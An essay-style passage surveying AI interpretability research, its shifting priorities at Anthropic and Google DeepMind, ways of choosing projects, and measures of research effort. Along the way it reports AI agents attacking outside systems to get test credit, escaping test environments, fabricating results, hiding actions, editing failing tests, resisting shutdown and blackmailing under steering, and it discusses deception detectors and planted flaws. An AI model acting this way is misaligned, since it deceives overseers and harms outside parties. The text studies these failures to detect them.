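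Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that trying to reverse-engineer models is flawed from the start. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use might be a paragraph long. Compressing a model that far leaves out the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the risks often arise in these cases. If so, mechanistic explanations are least reliable for the failures that worry Amodei.

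Critics also say that interpretability research has a poor track record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, the parts they had identified accounted for less of the model's performance.

The compression argument is a strong objection to seeking a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one to explaining a single failure, because a failure can have a simple cause even in a complicated network. For example, researchers found a single weight whose removal ruins Llama-7B without explaining the other seven billion or so. Nanda describes models as having some orderly structure and a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns, and guesses that deception belongs to the orderly part. If that is right, researchers might find deception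 without understanding the tail. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection holds if dangerous behaviour comes from odd combinations of those patterns.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models through representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how each part produces them. Their examples include making models more honest and removing dangerous knowledge. Many probes and steering vectors fit this description, and these simpler white-box methods have often outperformed SAEs in practical comparisons. Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism therefore applies much more to full reverse-engineering than to the monitors that Nanda favours.

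An older and broader critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. It argues that this is especially true of countering deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is a partial counterexample, since its white-box results showed something the original behavioural tests had not.

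### How the positions have moved

Amodei still thinks looking inside models matters, but now names it alongside other safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the September 2026 essay lists interpretability among several uses for the time that slower development would provide. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* gave three factors that determine whether developers lose control of a model: how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong.

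Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction more clearly. It used to focus on fully explaining how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of real incidents. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so investigators who read only its text may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

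Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier. It now aims to explain single suspicious actions rather than show that a model is safe in general. For example, if a model added a security hole to monitoring software, the team would want to find out whether the model was scheming or confused. This is more realistic, because investigators need evidence about one event and don't have to rule out deception everywhere. A scheming model would justify raising the alarm and making extensive repairs, while a confused one might need only clearer instructions. The podcaster Robert Wiblin described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead" when he introduced an interview with Nanda.

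Both companies have therefore moved away from the complete scan that Amodei described in 2025. They still study severe failures, but they increasingly start from something a model has done.

### Whether everyday failures are good practice

Common failures are in some respects good practice for work on rare ones. Researchers have thousands of examples, can often check the right answer and can find out quickly whether a method works. Google DeepMind reports that work on probes for present-day misuse has produced useful lessons, and that some designs work much better than others on long texts. It also cites work showing that carefully built training data produces better probes for hallucination. These lessons are likely to help anyone who later builds a probe for sabotage, even if sabotage and hallucination have nothing in common inside the model.

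The structures themselves may carry over less well. A model usually lacks the fact when it invents a citation, but has the fact and withholds it when it lies about sabotage. A probe trained on invented citations might learn to detect ignorance, and would then miss the lie. Google DeepMind has found serious conceptual problems with simple approaches to detecting deception. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that lie detectors based on maps of a model's features have generally failed to beat simpler methods.

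Researchers should get better practice from everyday failures that resemble severe ones in the relevant way, and cheating on tests is a promising example. Coding agents sometimes edit a failing test instead of fixing the program. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to get credit for tests without solving them as intended. The attack may therefore have been an extreme case of the same failure. If so, researchers who study the everyday version are also studying the severe one, and they have far more examples to work with.

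Researchers could test whether ordinary cheating and severe failures share a cause. They would find a direction in a model's activity that drives cheating on ordinary coding tasks, then suppress it while rerunning a serious incident in a sealed simulation. Suppose the model attacks an outside system in 40 of 100 normal runs, in 38 when researchers suppress a random direction, and in 10 when they suppress the cheating direction. The cheating direction's causal contribution to the attacks would be (38 − 10)/40, or 70 per cent. If suppressing it stopped the ordinary cheating but left the attacks unchanged, the two failures would probably have different causes, and success with one would be weak evidence of success with the other.

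### Planted flaws and natural ones

Because severe failures are rare, researchers often study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The researchers know what the flaw is, so they can tell whether a tool has found it. They can also repeat the experiment and compare the model with a version that lacks the flaw. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and the difference may vary between tools.

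Training a model on one narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces in its activity, which would make white-box methods look more effective than they are. A comment on Nanda's post describes an opposite bias, which favors black-box methods. AI companies put great effort into making their chatbots sound friendly and well behaved, so a commercial model may learn to give reassuring answers whatever happens inside it. Researchers put much less effort into this with model organisms, so asking one about its aims may work better than asking a commercial model.

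The AuditBench experiments are a limited test of the comment's idea. If the idea is right, white-box tools should become relatively more useful as developers train a model harder to hide its flaw. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the auditing agent did worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone. This is some evidence against the idea, but that training was still far narrower than the work that goes into a commercial chatbot, and a better auditor might have used the tools more effectively.

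Google DeepMind is most interested in studying ordinary models, partly because natural misbehaviour is more realistic. There is also now a fair amount of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

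In natural cases, there is no known answer to check findings against. METR's investigators had so much data on the Hugging Face attack that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the models involved. According to Mother Jones, they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. If a white-box tool had indicated that the agents intended to deceive their developers, the investigators would have had no independent record of those intentions to compare with the result.

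Results from planted flaws would apply more convincingly to natural flaws if both developed in much the same way. Hacker-Opus is closer to this than most model organisms, because nobody trained it directly to attack outside organisations. Researchers could also gradually weaken a planted flaw, for example by using fewer of the examples that teach it or by adding more ordinary chatbot training afterwards, and record when each tool stops finding it. A tool that finds only the strongest version is unlikely to find a flaw that nobody planted.

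A more direct test would be to build a tool using planted flaws, fix its settings, and then run it on natural incidents where other evidence shows what the model did. Testing it on harmless runs of similar tasks would show how often it raises false alarms. The small number of incidents seriously limits this test. Four companies contributed models to METR's report, so an even split would give each company 11 incidents. If a tool caught 9 of the 11, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 98 per cent.

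Pooling incident records would help only partly, because a probe trained on one model's activity generally won't work on another's. Researchers would have to train a new probe for each model and rerun the incidents on that model, which outsiders can't do with only a transcript. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent investigators run the models involved and examine their training data.

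## How researchers, laboratories and funders choose what to study

METR's proposals would let outsiders run models and examine records that AI companies mostly keep private. Such access strongly influences what interpretability researchers study, as do publishing customs, grants and the problems supervisors give newcomers. Researchers who are free to choose their own projects disagree about how to choose them.

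### Who can study which models

Most white-box methods need a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues see a tension between this requirement and the field's aims, because researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, whose weights companies usually keep private. Outsiders therefore work on open models, and often on small ones because they need less memory and computation. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each and fit on a laptop. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes to load, and a researcher who ablates thousands of its parts one by one has to run it thousands of times.

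Companies can't inspect the internals of each other's models. After Google DeepMind found an instruction that made Gemini accept shutdown every time, Palisade discovered that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even when given that instruction. Google DeepMind's team had no way to investigate the Codex models properly, so it could only guess that they tend to treat a shutdown script as a coding puzzle.

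Researchers inside a company can also make discoveries that outsiders can't, because they can read private records. For example, Google DeepMind's team searched transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro and found some signs that the model recognised tests, as well as odd displays of frustration, including one in which the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

Researchers at a company can also choose what to study because of the company's problems. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests because the company's safety tests had stopped being informative just before a release. But companies also have the best records of ordinary failures, since users' conversations pass through their servers, so they could do much more research on invented citations than outsiders can.

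### What publication rewards

Orgad and colleagues argue that the field gives researchers little reason to show that their work is useful. Reviewers accept papers for new methods alone, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Interpretability also has no agreed benchmarks. In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on benchmarks that have become more realistic over time, moving for example from handwritten digits to photographs.

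Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. The share would probably be higher at a general conference, since these authors had chosen a workshop about practical use. But one sceptical reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the attempt to understand networks completely and argues that these customs also discourage rigour. Gao writes that the strictest available tests give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers must use weaker ones. Anyone who adopts a somewhat stricter test must work harder for a result that looks no better than earlier ones, and few people want to write that paper. Reviewers may therefore undervalue both usefulness, as one side complains, and rigour, as the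 other does.

Personal taste matters too. Google DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards elaborate and intellectually satisfying techniques.

### Mentors, problem lists and grants

Many researchers begin with a problem that somebody else chose. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The features for known and unknown names came from a MATS project that Google DeepMind supervised. In Anthropic's fellows programme, Kola Ayonrinde led a project that improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The original lens averages measurements from many positions in a text, including some very noisy ones, while the new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Such programmes can produce good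 work quickly, but they also lead more researchers to work on the supervising laboratory's agenda.

Published lists of problems have a similar influence. In 2022 Neel Nanda posted 200 open problems for people who wanted to enter the field, including sections on toy language models and small algorithmic tasks. Three years later, his team at Google DeepMind advised researchers to hold projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the results may not apply to advanced models. Someone who followed the 2022 list could have built up the skills and habits that the team later warned about.

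Funders also publish lists of topics they want studied. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million. The areas included monitoring activations, practical uses of white-box methods, benchmarks for interpretability and toy models, so the call supported both practical and exploratory work. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project with about £15 million, and listed interpretability alongside subjects such as game theory and learning theory. Both funders were mainly concerned with risks from more advanced AI, so an applicant who wanted to reduce everyday errors would have had to explain how this would help with those risks.

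Still, researchers can often combine money from funders with different interests. Orgad and colleagues, for example, acknowledge support from Coefficient Giving, the US National Science Foundation, an American health research agency's programme on safe and explainable AI, and a grant linked to Samsung, among others.

Enthusiasm can attract funding before anyone has tested whether a method is useful. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after sparse autoencoders produced their first striking results in 2023. Most of the disappointing comparisons with simpler methods came later.

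### A goal, a task and a time limit

Google DeepMind's team concluded from its own work on sparse autoencoders that researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress. In December 2025 Google DeepMind published the procedure that the team now follows:

1. **Choose a goal.** The researcher works out how a project could help people prepare for much more capable AI, then picks an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. One example is being able to detect deception in future systems.
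2. **Choose a proxy task.** For this goal, it could be detecting when a present-day agent lies about having run tests. If success would not really be evidence of progress, the researcher picks another task.
3. **Try the simplest methods first.** These include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes. The researcher develops a new method only if they fail.
4. **Limit open exploration.** A researcher who starts from curiosity sets a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looks for a proxy task that tests whatever has turned up. If there isn't one, the researcher moves on or extends the period once.

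In what the team calls a focused project, researchers choose the goal and the task first, while in an exploratory project they follow an interesting observation and find the task afterwards. The task can be as simple as a prediction, but it shouldn't depend on the field's own concepts. For example, if a feature has a label that mentions tests and seems to have causal effects, the team considers that weak evidence. It is more impressed if a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

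One exploratory project, by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, asked what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version from before that training. For each token the reasoning model wrote, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*divergence = sum over possible tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)*

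*p* is the probability that one model assigns to a token, and *q* is the probability that the other assigns to it. Suppose the reasoning model gives the word "Wait" a probability of 50 per cent and the base model gives it 5 per cent. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. If the base model had given "Wait" 45 per cent, the divergence would have been about 0.005.

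The two models agreed on most tokens. They differed greatly mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsidered an earlier step. When Venhoff and Arcuschin supplied the word "Wait" and let the base model continue, it reconsidered fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack, and that training had mostly taught it when to do so.

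They then tested the idea with a hybrid of the two models. The base model wrote the answers, the reasoning model only decided when the base model should backtrack, and a steering vector made it backtrack at those points. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The most informative control would be a hybrid that backtracks equally often but at random points. If it did just as well, the timing would not matter, and the explanation would be wrong.

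The project started with a simple measurement and led to a test that could have failed. But like many earlier circuit studies, it explains something the model does successfully. A researcher could connect it to a failure by checking whether wrong answers often come from runs in which the model should have backtracked but didn't.

### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

A team that tries hard enough to do well on a proxy task may improve its score without getting closer to the goal. This can happen by chance. Suppose a team tests 100 lie detectors that guess at random on 20 transcripts, half of them honest. Each detector has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right, so the chance that at least one of the 100 will do so is about 88 per cent. The team can catch this error by testing the best detector on new transcripts.

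New transcripts won't help if the task is a poor substitute for the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such statements, and on any new examples of the same kind, but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep checking whether success on the task reflects progress toward the goal, and to replace the task if it doesn't.

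Google DeepMind admires the game in which teams searched for a model's planted objective, but sees this problem there too. A small share of the documents in the teams' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. A developer worried about an unknown objective may have nothing similar to search.

### Using tasks only at the end

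Jack Lindsey of Anthropic led a group of five that worked differently, according to a description Google DeepMind wrote with his help. The group starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

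The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the group wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards believing that it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often. A higher blackmail rate would have been a bad target, because the researchers would have selected whatever made the model misbehave. Even a sensible target, such as stopping the model from mentioning tests, would not have been enough, because several vectors stopped these mentions completely without increasing blackmail. The group had to explore further to understand the results.

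Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a precise goal before noticing that the direction along which the model's activity varied most seemed to represent this character. This gave them their first testable questions, such as whether keeping activity high in that direction makes the model resist jailbreaks without losing its abilities. With a limit of two weeks and one extension, they might have stopped before finding it.

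Google DeepMind accepts that this approach works for Lindsey's group and attributes its success partly to good judgement and partly to access. Those among the first to look inside a new model are likely to find something interesting wherever they start. Outsiders studying an open model that hundreds of others have examined are less likely to, so a time limit makes more sense for them.

### Galileo's telescope

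*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) is a reply to Google DeepMind by David Bau, who helped develop the method for editing single facts in a model. Bau describes three purposes for interpretability. The first is to detect deception, which he considers the most practical. The second, which he considers the most important, is to help people understand more in a world full of capable AI. The third is to investigate what thinking is, now that people can take apart a second kind of intelligence.

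Bau gives Galileo's astronomy as an example of research that nobody could have justified in advance by its likely benefits. He compares pragmatic interpretability to the spectacles that Murano's glassmakers were making by 1600. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built an improved version the next year and used it to show the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter, which were evidence for the theory that the Earth is a planet.

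A reader, Davi, objected that the story made Galileo's curiosity look idle. Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, added this background to the essay and wrote that some questions are more important than others.

With this correction, Bau's position is closer to that of Google DeepMind, which also advises curious researchers to start where important discoveries seem likely. They still disagree about whether the researcher needs to foresee a practical benefit. Practical work also deserves some of the credit in Bau's story, because Galileo depended on lenses and a design that craftsmen had developed for customers. The story also describes a success, and to know how often curiosity leads to discoveries, we would also have to count the people who pointed new instruments at things and learned nothing.

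A commenter on Google DeepMind's post makes a similar argument, using Newton and Darwin as examples. They could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. The commenter thinks that considering only plans likely to work within ten years would have made things worse. Google DeepMind replies that undirected research may well produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and that part of the field should do it. But the team thinks too many researchers will choose it anyway, because they enjoy it.

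The case for a time limit depends on whether good projects look promising early. Suppose that 10 of 100 exploratory projects would succeed if researchers gave each one 26 weeks. Without a limit, the 100 projects take 2,600 weeks of work, or 260 weeks per success. Now suppose researchers check every project after two weeks and continue only those that look promising. The table shows two possible results, assuming in both cases that a fifth of the 90 bad projects look promising.

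| Good projects that look promising after two weeks | Projects continued | Total work | Successes | Work per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 26 | 824 weeks | 8 | 103 weeks |
| 2 of 10 | 20 | 680 weeks | 2 | 340 weeks |

In the first case, the limit more than halves the work needed for each success. In the second, good projects look no better than bad ones after two weeks, and the limit increases the work needed for each success. The largest breakthroughs may be more like the second case. Researchers could study this by recording their expectations after two weeks and comparing them with the projects' results.

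### The case for complete understanding

Gao defends ambitious interpretability by pointing to foreseeable benefits. He first argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that complete explanations would make it easier to tell what a model is doing when its behaviour fits several explanations. Similarly, a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once because it lets programmers stop a program and inspect everything. Programmers often look for bugs by printing a few values at a time instead, which gives them a partial and sometimes misleading picture.

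The second argument is that the most capable future systems will probably differ greatly from current models. Developers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares such fixes to repairing software by switching settings on and off until it runs again. Developers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

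Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards complete understanding without waiting for practical results. One test replaces a feature's activity with the activity predicted from its written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, takes activity that should be irrelevant if a proposed circuit is correct and replaces it with activity from other inputs, which should then leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

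Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. The 2022 circuit for choosing between names in GPT-2 Small contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and left out the neuron layers. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in new models they trained to have few connections. Gao expects the technique to extend to existing models, and hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and apply the lessons to building the next model.

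A commenter objects that complete human understanding is impossible because models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. The commenter argues that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong. If Gao would accept well-supported but uncertain answers, the commenter sees little difference between Gao's approach and pragmatic interpretability.

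Another commenter gives a reason to continue that may be stronger. If developers train a model to avoid triggering a simple internal signal of bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from that signal. A detailed explanation of the behaviour might let developers correct its cause instead. The argument also applies to everyday failures, and Goodfire took a precaution against this kind of hiding when it trained Gemma to make things up less often.

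### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey gives several reasons why the Anthropic team shifted from seeking complete understanding to work that could improve safety within 18 months, a change announced in December 2026. Lindsey says the company needs interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect later models. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, including at OpenAI, which found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has to explain the causes of incidents such as Claude's attacks on real systems to the public. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

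Anthropic as a whole was moving in the same direction. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

The team had also found a more promising kind of tool, the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used to investigate those attacks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains them. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original. The training does not directly require the description to be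 readable or true, so the team checked its findings with other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model recognised a test without writing that it had. It also helped an AI agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than the baselines did.

Anthropic's team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but it no longer insists on breaking a network into its smallest components first. It now chooses problems largely in response to incidents, so the most serious failures will probably get more attention than invented citations and ignored instructions, which rarely cause an incident that a company has to explain in public.

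### Judging research by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on a laboratory's incidents. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that somebody would not have made without the insight. For example, a developer might remove bad training data, a doctor might override a model's diagnosis, or a regulator might require an audit.

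They judge actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

| Concreteness | Validation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The proposal that neuron layers work as a memory of keys and values |
| High | Low | Proposed ways to check a scientific model so that people can trust its predictions |
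| High | High | Methods for editing facts, and the analysis of Claude's activations during a safety audit |

The first and last rows show how research can become more actionable over time, since the idea of a memory led others to the editing methods. Orgad and colleagues therefore value exploratory work and do not ask every paper to produce an immediate benefit. Their checklist asks researchers to:

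1. define a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve
2. identify who would use the findings
3. describe what those people could do with them
4. carry out the action, where possible, and measure the result
5. test it on large models and realistic data
6. check that it beats standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its users explanations they can use.

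Hallucination projects differ in how well they meet the checklist. Goodfire's probes address a clear problem, have an obvious user (the developer), and have produced a measured reduction in false claims, although a stronger baseline would help. The study of known and unknown names meets the first three points fairly well, but not yet the fourth.

A successful action does not prove that the insight behind it was right. Fact editing has strong validation on this scale, but Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact hardly helped predict where to edit it. The definition also requires that people would not have taken the action without the insight, which is hard to check. Orgad and colleagues say induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design, but its designers might have used a similar memory test anyway. To apply the definition strictly, researchers would have to compare teams with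 the insight to teams without it.

### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Some of these disputes are about facts, so evidence could settle them. Google DeepMind wants research to be useful within about ten years, and it favours quick results because it takes seriously the chance that very capable AI will arrive in two to five years. But it would still want frequent tests if such AI were 20 years away, so better forecasts would not change its whole approach. Shorter timelines don't clearly favour one side. They leave less time to reach a complete understanding, but more capable AI agents could do much of the research.

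Another factual question is whether future systems will resemble today's. Google DeepMind expects the first really dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, which would make present-day tasks good practice. Gao expects large differences, in which case general principles would be more valuable than methods that happen to work now.

They also disagree about the rate of progress, partly because they measure different things. Google DeepMind was disappointed that sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors. Gao points to smaller circuits in specially trained models. Cammarata points to the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret until ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to 99 to 100 per cent. These observations may all be true, but a fairer comparison would give each approach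 the same models and time, then test which best predicts the models' behaviour on new inputs.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Bau wants to know what thinking is, whether or not the answer is useful. Google DeepMind's main aim is for the arrival of very capable AI to go well. Some safety researchers object to interpretability research that makes models perform better, because it could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues count better performance as a benefit, along with safety and human learning. They cite research, which Bau also admires, in which chess grandmasters learned new ideas from the program AlphaZero.

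Google DeepMind distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, which aims to solve present-day problems. The team thinks some applied projects are excellent, but it uses present-day tasks mainly to learn what will work on later models. It could therefore study invented citations for a year and consider the project a success because it learned a great deal about building probes, even if chatbots still invented citations as often as before.

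## How to measure whether effort matches practical difficulty

Google DeepMind could call that year a success because it judges projects by what they teach about future models. Anyone who criticises the whole field for studying the wrong failures needs evidence of how much effort researchers put into each kind of failure and how much trouble each kind causes instead. Published figures on effort cover citations, papers and staff. Most figures on trouble come from news reports.

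### Who uses interpretability research

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how much interpretability research influences other research. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, along with the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. They then used a classifier to find the papers on interpretability and analysis among the 185,384 collected. They also surveyed 138 people who work on language processing and sorted 556 papers by theme.

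Researchers in other areas use interpretability work. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper, and most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects. Of the survey respondents who worked in other areas, 60 per cent said interpretability gave them research ideas. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, and found that over 33 per cent proposed a new method.

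Interpretability research seems to have less influence on the work that shapes products. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the field, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Among respondents, 31 per cent thought interpretability was unimportant for engineering large language models, the worst result among five areas. Most thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower without the field, but not impossible. People who worked in the field gave it less credit than outsiders did, perhaps because outsiders read only its best-known papers.

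Orgad and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that interpretability research has mainly conceptual influence, because most citations don't credit it with changing how anyone trains, designs or tests models. That seems fair for a typical citation, though the papers with new methods are exceptions. The study can't show whether the research improved any products, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. The study also counted analysis of behaviour alone as interpretability, and its main sample left out the blogs and forums where much of the research on model internals appears.

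Citations can't show what would have happened without the research, either. In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) tried to estimate this by comparing papers on a topic with other papers from the same years. If the topic group's count rises from 100 to 200 while the comparison group's rises from 100 to 150, the topic gets credit for 50 instead of 100. On their measure, deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability. But the method assumes that both groups were already growing at similar rates, and for deep learning they weren't in most of the areas checked. The data also end in 2020, before most research on how chatbots work internally.

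Reviewers' opinions are a more direct test of usefulness, but the workshop figure of 21.8 per cent counts every paper that even one reviewer found not actionable enough. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each reviewer would have flagged only about 8 per cent of papers, and at least two would have flagged the same paper in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Real reviewers probably agree more often. Reviewers can also find a paper actionable when it helps with a problem that few users have.

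### Counting papers and staff

Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical AI safety research, lists papers and estimates the number of full-time staff for each research agenda. The table gives some of its figures for the year to November 2025.

| Agenda | Papers | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mainly SAEs) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Activation engineering (mainly steering) | 15 | 20–100 |
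| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 50–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | 10–50 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

The number of papers is a poor measure of effort. Sparse coding researchers published a third more papers than reverse engineering researchers, with about half as many people. A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on a new model and publish the result fairly quickly, while tracing a circuit may take months. Company researchers may also spend a year on a problem and publish nothing.

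The staff figures are rough too. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the survey uses only public information and mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The figures also predate the changes of direction that Google DeepMind and Anthropic announced in December 2025 and December 2026.

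A second estimate, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is based on organisations instead of agendas. It counts 122 staff at organisations labelled "interpretability", about a fifth of the 604 people it counts in technical AI safety. The label covers all 40 people counted at Anthropic and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind, although both companies have interpretability teams. The estimates are partly guesswork, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader pointed out that revisions had always raised earlier figures, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

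Paper counts depend on where one looks and what one searches for. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that the database Web of Science had 23 publications from 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" and 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence". For 2023, the database had nine under "mechanistic interpretability", while Mosbach and colleagues counted 160 interpretability papers at just two conferences, partly because their category was much broader.

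Even perfect counts of this kind would not measure how much effort goes into studying each failure, because the categories mostly describe methods. Someone listed under sparse coding might be studying invented facts, sabotage or grammar. Lie and deception detection is the only white-box agenda in Shallow Review named after a kind of failure. The survey also covers only research on the safety of very capable future AI, so it would leave out a project meant only to make today's chatbots more accurate.

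### Comparing research topics with failures in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured how much published research addresses problems that arise after companies release AI products. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and known problems, such as "hallucinations", "misinformation" and "clinician". These topics appeared in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers.

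They conclude that companies severely neglect such problems. However, the percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, and only about one in eight of those concerned safety or reliability. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers than universities did to the failures that users meet most often. The search for hallucinations, coding errors and factual mistakes found 24 company papers (1.6 per cent of their output) and 28 university papers (0.8 per cent), after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors. A keyword search would also miss a relevant paper that used words such as "truthfulness" or "calibration".

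The evidence of neglect is stronger for other problems. The companies published only 8 papers on misinformation and 6 on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. Only 4 papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, which companies widely use to make their products safer. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a tradition of research on existential risk, but counting papers can't test either explanation. Companies may also fix problems without publishing, as OpenAI may have done when it reduced false claims in ChatGPT.

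Other researchers have compared safety and security research with real incidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) concluded that the vocabulary of AI safety describes a range of real failures, but that fully explaining them also requires accounting for the social setting in which people use a system. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared AI vendors' policies on reporting security faults with 1,130 incidents and the topics of academic security papers. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for interpretability.

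### What incident databases record

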